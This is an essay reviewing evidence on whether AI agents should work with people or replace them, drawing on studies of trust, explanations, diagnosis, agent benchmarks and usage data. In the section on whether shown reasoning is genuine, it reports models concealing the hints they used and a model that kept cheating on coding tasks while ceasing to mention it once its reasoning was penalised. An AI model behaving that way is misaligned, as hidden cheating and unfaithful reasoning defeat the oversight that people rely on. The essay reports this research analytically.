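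The main problem was that participants trusted the AI too little. They gave it about a quarter of the weight that was optimal under the model. When their first answer differed from GPT-4o's, they ended up following GPT-4o 70% of the time. A simulated rule that weighed the two answers better followed it 92% of the time and scored 87.7%, still slightly below the AI alone. Double counting, the study's headline mechanism, could hardly have mattered because the estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so it still needs a test in a field where overlap is high.

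This undertrust seems to contradict the findings of Marcoccia and colleagues, whose participants readily gave in to the AI. The procedure may explain the difference, since ChatBench participants had already committed to an answer when they saw the AI's, and people tend to defend answers they have given. If so, designers could reduce overreliance by asking users for their own view first, but this risks making them ignore good advice.

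With Llama, the simulated rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the participants. Kong and colleagues attribute this to participants being able to read the AI's response and judge its reasoning, while the rule used only a confidence score for the person and an accuracy figure for the AI. This slightly supports showing people how an AI got its answer, at least when the AI is often wrong.

An earlier paper by the same group, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), is more determinist. It argues that if AI keeps improving and people get no better at using it, AI working alone will eventually outperform the team of person and AI. But in the later model, the team stays ahead however good the AI becomes if the AI shares none of the person's evidence and the person gives the AI at least half the proper weight. The value of the bakery's loads is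 evidence that the AI doesn't share. People's place in the team would then depend less on how clever they are than on whether they know things that nobody has given the AI.

### Does it help to see the reasoning?

The case for white-box agents assumes that people make better decisions when they can see how an AI reached its answer. Researchers have often tested a simpler version of this idea by adding explanations to the AI's advice. The results were disappointing at first. Amin and colleagues summarise research from 2021 in which explanations didn't appear to reduce overreliance on AI, and mention that some studies found an increase. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to whether human-AI teams outperformed the better of the person or the AI working alone.

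An explanation can mislead because people may take it as a sign of competence. If a wrong answer comes with a fluent argument, a reader who can't check the argument has more reason to believe the answer.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) suspected that the experiments had given people no chance to learn when they could rely on the AI. For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they reviewed the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical experiment was one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included such feedback.

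Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. When people saw explanations but got no feedback, teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31. When people got both, teams did better by 0.30. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right, and so learn which explanations to trust.

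The figure of 0.30 is much less certain than the figure of −0.31. It rests on 24 results, against 148 for explanations without feedback, and its plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48. The comparison is also between different studies, none of which varied the feedback itself. *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, an October 2026 press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes the earlier verdict on human-AI teams as "overly pessimistic". That may be right, but testing it would require an experiment that gives feedback to some participants and not to others. In the 2026 meta-analysis, teams whose AI gave explanations showed a larger improvement over people working alone, which is encouraging but does not show whether they beat the AI.

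If feedback makes explanations useful, white-box agents will work best in jobs where people soon learn whether they were right. Programmers do, but the bakery's lawyer would learn whether clause 14 was adequate only if a load spoiled, which might take years or never happen. Lawyers might practise on old contracts whose outcomes are known, and a firm that kept records of its white-box reviews could use them for this.

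The experiments also differ from Unger and Narayanan's proposal in that participants could usually only accept or reject the AI's answer after reading the explanation, not correct an assumption halfway through. An experiment that let the bakery's lawyer choose only between two finished contracts would have missed the value of the lawyer's correction about the cargo. The research on explanations therefore gives good reason to expect that displaying more text won't be enough, but the value of being able to step in remains almost untested.

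### What people learn and lose

A team's score also doesn't measure how working with AI affects the person's own ability. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included arithmetic and reading comprehension. Some participants had an AI assistant for about ten minutes and then lost it. They did better while they had it, but afterwards they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to give up on a problem.

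Liu and colleagues think the assistant led people to expect immediate answers, which made working through a difficulty feel less worthwhile. Ten minutes is too short for anyone to forget arithmetic, which supports the idea that participants' effort changed rather than their knowledge. Trials this short also can't show whether years of AI use would weaken a professional's skills. Participants may simply have been annoyed at losing the assistant and recovered an hour later.

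People can gain a different skill at the same time. Berger and colleagues had task-by-task data for three of the experiments they reviewed. In those experiments, participants learned over time to side with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. So someone could get better at using an AI while getting worse at the work itself, and an employer who measured only the assisted work would see steady improvement.

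In the 2024 meta-analysis, teams did better than either the person or the AI alone where people were good at the task without help. In skin diagnosis, clinicians caught errors that non-experts missed. A partnership would therefore be hard to sustain if using the AI made people less able to work alone, because they would lose some of the ability that makes them useful to the team.

The design of an AI tool may affect how much skill its users lose. In The Atlantic, David Autor and James Manyika, an executive at Google, compare two aids for pilots. An autopilot flies the plane and hands it back when something goes wrong. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 in June 2009, the autopilot disengaged, and a crew with little recent practice at flying by hand lost control of a plane that could still fly. A head-up display projects the plane's direction and speed onto a transparent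 screen in front of the pilot, who keeps flying. If the display fails during a landing, the pilot's hands are already on the controls.

Autor and Manyika add that airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land with head-up displays than when the plane lands itself. This comes from industry experience, not a controlled experiment, and pilots may choose different methods in different weather. A trial like Liu and colleagues' could compare an assistant that gives answers with one that only displays relevant information. If the aviation example applies to AI assistants, people should keep more of their ability with the second.

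### Diagnosis, the hard case

The strongest evidence against collaboration between people and AI now comes from medical diagnosis, where the argument for it has seemed most natural. Autor and Manyika begin with an experiment in which radiologists used CheXpert, an AI tool for reading chest X-rays. The tool was more accurate than two-thirds of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. They often overrode its confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones.

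Autor and Manyika blame CheXpert's design. It was built to read scans the way a radiologist does, but it couldn't take in the medical histories and conversations radiologists also use. When its reading differed from a doctor's, it couldn't explain why, and the doctor could only choose one or the other. They argue that a tool built for collaboration would let the doctor and the tool find the source of the disagreement, as two doctors would. They also write that the radiologists' accuracy declined, a stronger claim than the finding they quote.

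The CheXpert experiment shows that one tool of this kind failed as an adviser, but not that a collaborative tool would have succeeded. Testing that would require building one and trying it on the same scans. Autor and Manyika's best evidence that doctors and AI can complement each other is a *PNAS* study of 2,133 diagnostic cases. They report that doctors and AI together were right in roughly 85% more cases than doctors alone, and in 15 to 20% more than an AI alone.

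More recent studies have compared doctors with much stronger AI. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one published in *Science* in April. Researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center gave an OpenAI reasoning model a series of tests, including the cases of patients whom the Boston hospital's emergency department had already treated. The model matched and often outperformed doctors.

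In October, Microsoft published a larger comparison in the same journal, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the possibilities and settle on a diagnosis. 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the main results:

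| Cases | Doctors without references | Doctors with references | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22% | 36% | 83% |

On a separate set of emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and doctors 47%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that an earlier version of the study had tested doctors under unrealistic conditions. It had barred 21 general physicians from using textbooks or consulting colleagues, and they had scored 20% against the AI's 85.5%. The new study partly answers this objection, because it let doctors use textbooks and internet searches. These helped a good deal but still left the doctors 47 percentage points behind.

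The doctors were also generalists working alone. Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams of doctors. The gap between the AI and the people who would normally handle these patients is therefore probably smaller than the gap in the table.

Microsoft's study shows that its system beats generalists by a wide margin. The reported comparisons don't include doctors working with the AI, so the study doesn't show whether a doctor using the system would do better or worse than the system alone.

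The arithmetic from the hotel reviews suggests that a doctor would find it hard to improve on the AI's diagnoses. This again assumes that the two make independent mistakes and that the doctor always chooses one of their two diagnoses. With accuracies of 36% for the doctor and 83% for the AI, exactly one would be right in about 59% of the hardest cases, and the AI would be right in nearly nine out of ten of those. The doctor would have to choose correctly in about 90% of these disagreements just to match the AI working alone. Always choosing correctly would raise the team's accuracy to 89%, six points above the AI's. In the emergency cases, the doctor would need to choose correctly about 82% of the time to match the AI, and the team's maximum accuracy would again be 89%.

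Autor and Manyika wrote in August 2025 that AI probably wouldn't be ready to meaningfully replace experts' work for most of the next decade. That now looks too cautious for diagnosing a disease from a written case. They allowed that AI would take on some diagnostic tasks alone and might do better without a doctor. Their broader claim was about the whole job, which also involves examining the patient, explaining the options and deciding on treatment with someone who may be frightened or not want it.

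A simulated case also favors the AI more than a real consultation would, because the doctor and the system get their information from the same file. The doctor, like a chess player, has no private evidence to contribute. In a real consultation, a doctor might notice that a patient is struggling to breathe or is giving the answers their spouse wants to hear. The MIT model implies that this kind of evidence could keep a doctor useful to a much stronger AI, as long as nobody has recorded it and passed it on to the AI.

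EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft is now working with Beth Israel Deaconess on a study of real patients in the emergency department and on the wards. The study could measure what doctors add if it tests both the system alone and doctors who use the system and can examine the patients.

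## Tests of agents, alone and with a person

Unger and Narayanan claim that some attempts to automate all human labour are technically unpromising. Most jobs include weeks of work on problems that nobody has fully described, so a test of this claim needs to last longer than the diagnosis of a written case, which a doctor or an AI system can finish in one sitting.

The most demanding tests of this kind have been in AI research, because an agent that could do AI research could help build its own successors. AI research is a favourable case for automation, since the work happens on computers and AI companies understand it better than any other job. If agents fall short there, they will probably fall short in most professions, but they might succeed there and still be useless to a nurse or a plumber.

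### The length of task an agent can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's ability by its time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. An agent with a time horizon of 27 hours may finish such tasks much sooner than a person would.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation. METR estimates how long a human expert takes over each task, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

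P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The update also found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in the autumn of 2028. These findings are the best single piece of evidence against calling automation technically unpromising.

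Succeeding half the time is a low standard for an employee, though. Suppose the horizon is 27 hours and *k* is 0.86, an invented but reasonable value. The agent would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five and a half hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about eight minutes. The last figure isn't reliable, because an S-shaped curve predicts poorly at its extremes. But the example shows how an agent can have a long time horizon and still be too unreliable to leave alone, which was Narayanan's complaint in Seoul.

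*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take, and found the trend more robust than the individual horizons. METR had used the average time of people who succeeded, which makes a task look easier than it is if many others tried and failed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and this untested bias could change the doubling time too.

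Some doublings were also easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This made part of the early rise easier, but the best models are now well past that range. Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with length beyond it, so the finding gives no reason to expect a slowdown from here.

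A larger doubt is whether AI has improved as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautions that progress on other work may not have sped up in the same way. The results were much weaker on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

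### The same measure inside AI companies

OpenAI has published figures on the tasks its researchers give agents. Agents finished 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This implies a time horizon of two or three hours in OpenAI's everyday research, about a tenth of METR's figure.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the gap much higher, using the stricter standard of 80% success. At that standard, METR's trend implied that the best models in September could handle tasks of an estimated 26.7 hours. The companies' internal data implied tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, so the estimate was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's.

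Naam's multiples are probably too large. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, and METR's November measurement was about the same length at the easier standard of 50%, so some of the gap is between the extrapolation and METR's measurement, not between METR's measurement and workplace results. Naam also acknowledges the objection that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. Even so, the 46% alone shows the direction of the gap. Researchers delegate whatever they need done that day, including tasks without the clear instructions and definite answers that benchmark designers look for.

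The internal figures also suggest that agents' success at real work depends more on the type of task than on its length. If agents succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, making a task about fifteen times longer lowers their success rate by only 34 percentage points. Success varied more by type. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A manager who knew only how long each job took would therefore guess poorly which ones to delegate.

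OpenAI still describes its agents as working for people. Its September post *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. OpenAI presents this as a stage towards an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, which it aims to have by March 2028.

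Evidence from Anthropic is harder to use. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and Newsroom America reports that it found a possible doubling in speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence could be read in more than one way.

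### Choosing which experiments to run

Researchers also need what the field calls taste, which includes knowing what problems to work on, what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the last two. It set eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model, and split the work between two roles. A "Researcher" described each experiment in words and interpreted the results. A "Coder", always the model Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the programs. The Researcher was either an AI model or one of 24 human experts, and the Coder wasn't told which. Everyone had 40 hours on a single powerful graphics processor, spread over at most five days.

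Jaffe and Sherburn scored taste by how little computing a Researcher needed. If an expert needed 20 processor hours to reach a certain score and a model needed ten, the model's multiplier was 2. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs each cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' runs. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

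The quality of the final result grew more slowly, doubling relative to the experts about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. The two trends can differ because progress on a problem usually slows as the easy improvements run out. Near the end of a run, an expert may need many extra hours for a small gain, so a model that is only slightly better can match the expert's final score in half the time. The faster trend matters most to companies short of computing power, and the slower one matters most to anyone who wants a better final result.

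TasteVal is awkward for advocates of collaboration, because each human expert was in effect leading a human-AI team. The expert chose the experiments and an AI did the technical work, an arrangement close to Narayanan's picture of the crane operator, but the expert still lost to an AI in the same position. However, the experts were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so TasteVal did not test an expert and Opus 5.5 choosing experiments together. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems whose results were easy to check and came back quickly. Because the problems were given, TasteVal did not test deciding what to work on, which is the first part of taste by Jaffe and Sherburn's definition.

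### The rejected papers

Kapoor and Narayanan helped run the CRUX test of agents on open-ended AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls the method a shadow evaluation. The questions came from two unpublished papers, and researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work as they would a submission to a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far anyone can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model built for tables is given data that no longer resembles its training data.

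Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web. The reviewers gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments unprincipled, the conclusions unsupported and the prose close to unreadable. One reviewer described the writing as "dense and heavily hedged, often to the point of obscuring what was actually done".

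The agents' engineering was good. They debugged their own computing environment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Twelve collaborators had made predictions beforehand. Eleven of them answered a question about whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, and nine expected that they would. The reviewers also noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

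The agents made poor decisions about what to do next. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested their most ambitious ideas on small, hand-made datasets and gave them up within ten hours after disappointing results. The AI reviewers they could consult raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of changing the experiments. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

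Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so they may have preferred their own approach. The result also supports a position Narayanan has taken publicly. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and reran one experiment with an OpenAI model and different software, and that run failed in much the same ways. Their paper appeared in August, and stronger models have come out since.

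Under the experiment's design, nobody who knew the subject advised the agents during the six days. Judging by the record, such advice would probably have helped in the first ten hours, when each agent dropped a promising idea because of a test that was too small to settle anything. A researcher who saw that step could have objected in one sentence. White-box agents are meant for this situation, and an experiment that allowed the original authors to advise the agents for ten minutes a day would directly test Unger and Narayanan's proposal.

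### Why the results are compatible

| Test | What the agent had to do | Who or what scored it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons (Kinniment and colleagues) | Finish set tasks with checkable answers | Mostly a computer | Half succeed at up to 27 hours |
| TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn) | Choose experiments to improve a given score | A computer | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |
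| Shadow evaluation (Kirgis and colleagues) | Answer an open question and write a paper | The question's original researchers | Both papers rejected |

An agent in the first two tests could tell whether it was doing well. In TasteVal, each experiment returned a number, and higher was better. In the shadow evaluation, the agent had to decide what would count as an answer, how much evidence was enough, and whether a failed experiment meant a bad idea or a bad experiment. The model may also explain some of the difference in results, since Opus 5.5, which led TasteVal, is newer than Opus 4.8. Separating these explanations would require running Opus 5.5 in the shadow evaluation.

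Other tests of judgement gave similar results to the shadow evaluation. Anthropic built a benchmark, TASTE, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Researchers agreed with its labels on which proposal was better 77% of the time, while the model Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions, but their concrete approaches were very different from the researchers'. Both benchmarks score agents on agreement with people, so an agent would score badly for an excellent idea that no one else had thought of.

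In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models reviewed five papers written by agents that had chosen their own research question. They rated the papers high on correctness and low on novelty and clarity, and put most of them at the level of a workshop, where researchers present smaller or unfinished work. Neither clearly recommended any of them for a main conference. It is uncertain whether AI reviewers can tell good research from bad. Kirgis and colleagues point out that their AI reviewers rejected two bad papers, but reviewers that reject every paper would have done the same.

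If AI reviewers turn out to be reliable, the case for automation would be stronger, because developers could use their verdicts to train agents. Research judgement would then become more like coding, where work can be scored. Agents' present weakness in open-ended work is therefore a poor reason for a permanent division of labour.

Small failures also compound over long projects. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit research institute, asked agents to turn research ideas into working code and a written report. In spring 2026 its best agent often completed 60 to 70% of the steps, but it finished only 3% of the projects without a fault. If each step had a 65% chance of success and failures were independent, a project of eight steps would succeed about 3% of the time. A person could rescue many of these projects by repairing the failed steps, but with about a third of the steps failing, they might prefer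 to do the work themselves.

The technical half of Unger and Narayanan's claim is therefore weak for work that someone can specify and a computer can check, because automation of that work is advancing quickly. But the agents tested in 2026 still needed somebody else's judgement for work that involves deciding what is worth doing. The evidence is too thin, and goes out of date too quickly, to show how long that will last.

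### Tests with nobody else in the room

None of these tests allowed a person to help the agent with the substance of its task, which is some evidence that researchers neglect collaboration. Kirgis and colleagues list 15 well-known evaluations and demonstrations of AI doing AI research. A program or a fixed rubric does most of the scoring in twelve of them, and only one, Agent Laboratory, is described as letting people give feedback between stages. The list leans toward automation because it was selected from work on automating research, and a similar list from a conference on human-computer interaction would look very different. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, the position paper that Unger and Narayanan cite, objects to this separation between the two fields.

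### Agents built to share a task

Only a few research groups have built tests in which an agent works with a person. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) puts the two in a shared workspace where either can act, send a message or wait at any time. The tasks are planning a trip, analysing a table of data and writing the related-work section of a research paper. The researchers scored whether the pair delivered a finished product and how good it was.

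When real users compared the finished products with those of a fully autonomous agent, they preferred the collaborative version in 86% of cases for travel, 74% for data analysis and 66% for the research paper. This order makes sense, because only the traveller knows whether they prefer cathedrals or beaches, while an agent can find earlier research without help. The figures cover only cases in which the pair finished. They also compare the pair only with an agent alone, so they don't show whether the users would have done as well by themselves.

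Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues described in 2025, comes closer to a white-box agent. It writes a plan for a task, which the user can edit before it starts work in a web browser. The user can watch the browser, interrupt or take over, and the agent asks for approval before actions that would be hard to undo, such as a purchase. The researchers tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that require an assistant to search the web and use tools. It answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about the task. It asked that user for help in only about a tenth of the tasks.

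A little help at the right moment can therefore improve the agent's results a lot, which is encouraging for a busy lawyer. But the "user" was another language model, which didn't get bored, misread the plan or approve things without looking. It also had information that the agent lacked. The experiment shows that the agent could use such information, but not that people at work would supply it. A trial with people would also measure how long they spent on the plan.

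Developers can also train a model to be a better partner. Language models usually learn from ratings of one response at a time, which rewards an immediate answer even when a question would have been more useful. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead simulated how the conversation might continue after each response and rewarded the responses that led to a good final result. In a study with 201 people, the method raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. This supports Narayanan's advice to train collaborative agents differently, and shows that the training can begin before developers have process traces from lawyers and doctors.

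These projects date from 2024 and 2025, and their models are far behind today's. The gap between the collaborative and autonomous versions could have shrunk since then, as it did in chess, because a stronger agent needs less help to answer a GAIA question. It would shrink less for holiday planning, because the agent needs information that only the traveller has.

### Whether the reasons shown are the real ones

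A white-box agent helps only if it relies on the steps it shows. Most current models write out their reasoning before answering, and researchers have tested how well this text explains the answer. In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions too, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

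Models trained to reason at length did somewhat better. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, put hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may disclose hints more or less often. A lawyer using a white-box agent with the same weakness might read a careful argument about clause 14 without learning that the agent had copied the clause from a template.

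Scoring agents on their intermediate steps, as Unger and Narayanan want, could make this worse. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on a coding task. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Developers who reward steps that look good to a lawyer could similarly get an agent that writes such steps but decides in some other way.

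The design of a white-box agent offers a partial defence, because users can change a step and see what happens. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model in this way by inserting mistakes into its reasoning, or cutting the reasoning short, and checking whether the answer changed. On some tasks it usually did, and on others the model gave the same answer regardless. A developer could test whether the bakery's agent uses its list of assumptions by changing "dry goods" to "cream cakes" in the list and checking whether the review changes.

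Another defence is to show evidence that a person can check without trusting the agent's account of itself. A source document, a calculation or a saved draft shows what an agent did, whatever its reasons were. In the shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs, found no significant misrepresentation of experiments, and could see how each agent had abandoned its ideas. The agents also supplied a script that reproduced their results. But the agents' papers were so dense that experts struggled to follow them, so a user may not understand an agent's work even when the agent discloses everything honestly.

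### Fast models and what they give up

The agenda's other main request is for speed, which is partly an engineering problem, and companies already sell faster models. A standard language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025 Inception Labs released Mercury, which starts from a rough version of a whole passage and refines many tokens at once, as image generators do with pixels. Its smaller coding model produced about 1,100 tokens a second on a standard processor. In February 2026 OpenAI instead used specialised chips to run GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that wrote more than 1,000 tokens a second and was meant for working with a programmer in real time.

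An agent that writes 20,000 tokens before replying keeps its user waiting for nearly seven minutes at 50 tokens a second, but only 20 seconds at 1,000 tokens a second.

OpenAI's fast model finished programming tests much sooner than the full-sized GPT-5.3-Codex but scored lower. For a white-box agent, the speed may be worth the loss in quality, because a user who sees a mistake after 20 seconds can correct it and try again several times before the slower model has replied once. The speed isn't worth it when the user can't recognise the mistake, as with the non-experts who deferred to a wrong diagnosis of skin cancer. A developer could also combine the two, with a fast model that talks to the user while a slower one works on the hard parts.

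Speech systems have gone furthest toward real-time interaction. Moshi, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, listens and talks at the same time, so a user can interrupt it mid-sentence. It responds in about a fifth of a second, roughly as quickly as people do in conversation. It was built on a small language model and answered factual questions much less accurately than the large text models of its day.

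Faster writing can't remove every wait, because agents also spend time on other things, such as running experiments. One agent in the shadow evaluation committed its last day to an experiment that took nine hours on three processors, and a model that wrote a thousand times faster would have waited just as long. In work of this kind, a useful partner would show a colleague the plan for an experiment before starting it, while the colleague could still point out that it was the wrong experiment.

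## Records and surveys of AI at work

Chat logs, payrolls and code archives contain evidence of how people use AI at work, where employers and employees choose the task and decide whether a person takes part, as researchers do in a laboratory test. These records can show how much people already collaborate with AI, and whether jobs fare better where they do. But AI companies own many of the most detailed records, and they choose what to publish.

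### How people use Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index tracks what people do with Claude. Anthropic last updated it on 26 June 2026. Claude itself reads samples of conversations and sorts each into one of five patterns, which Anthropic (2026), in the Index's March report, groups into automation and augmentation:

| Pattern | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with little or no further input | Automation |
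| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then asks for changes to the result | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through the task with Claude | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks Claude to explain something | Augmentation |

On Claude.ai, the chat website, the balance between the two has stayed fairly even:

| Conversations from | Augmentation | Automation |
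|---|---|---|
| First release | 57% | 43% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |
| February 2026 | 53% | Not reported |

The first row comes from a catalogue entry for Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues' *Anthropic Economic Index Report* (2026), and the February share comes from PPC Land. The August figures are calculated from the November figures and the change since the previous report, both of which Anthropic published. Some conversations fit neither group.

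Automation briefly overtook augmentation on the website and then fell back, so these figures don't show a steady trend. They also cover only the chat website, and programmers have been moving to tools that reach Claude through its API, the connection that lets other software use the model. People delegate more through the API. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about half of website conversations. Someone who used to discuss code with Claude on the website and now hands over whole tasks through another tool may therefore no longer appear in these figures.

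By February 2026 the automated share of API use had dropped sharply, but PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified, so the drop isn't evidence of a return to collaboration. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, splits a programming job into many small requests, and the Index labels each one as a separate task, so a single instruction from a programmer could generate dozens of tasks.

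The June report doesn't give an overall split. Anthropic (2026) explains there that most use was conversational a year earlier, but sessions now increasingly consist of long tasks that an agent carries out, and chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people work.

### What the sorting misses

The Index classifies individual conversations as automation or augmentation, and a conversation is usually a small part of a job. If an analyst asks Claude to draw a chart, the Index would count that as automation, though the chart may help the analyst think about a question that they answer themselves. It would count a student's request for an explanation as augmentation, even if the student read the explanation instead of working out the problem.

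The boundary between automation and augmentation is also debatable. Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a user who asks for an edited email and then wants it "more casual". That user judges and steers the work, which many people would call collaboration. If the Index counted feedback loops as augmentation, augmentation would have a larger lead.

Delegation and involvement can also rise together, and dividing conversations into two groups hides this. In work conversations that matched higher-wage occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as in those that matched lower-wage ones, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic thinks this looks more like augmenting labour than displacing it. The logs show that people stay involved in higher-wage work, but they don't record whether an employer later needs fewer of those people.

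According to the March report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to collaborate by iterating and less likely to issue a single directive. Their conversations succeeded about four percentage points more often, adjusted for task, model, country and type of use. Practice is only one possible explanation, because Claude judged the success and people who got poor results may have given up before six months had passed.

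### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked jobs using payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for other firms. Their August revision follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any time. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and divided them into five groups from least to most exposed.

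Exposure in this sense refers to what AI could do. Anthropic points out that, by the same measure, 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations are exposed, far above the share people actually do with Claude.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace with the others, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 they started with. They had 89, a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025.

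Older workers showed no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, so the records contain no sign of widespread job losses. Young people in exposed occupations were no more likely than others to leave or lose their jobs, but firms hired fewer of them.

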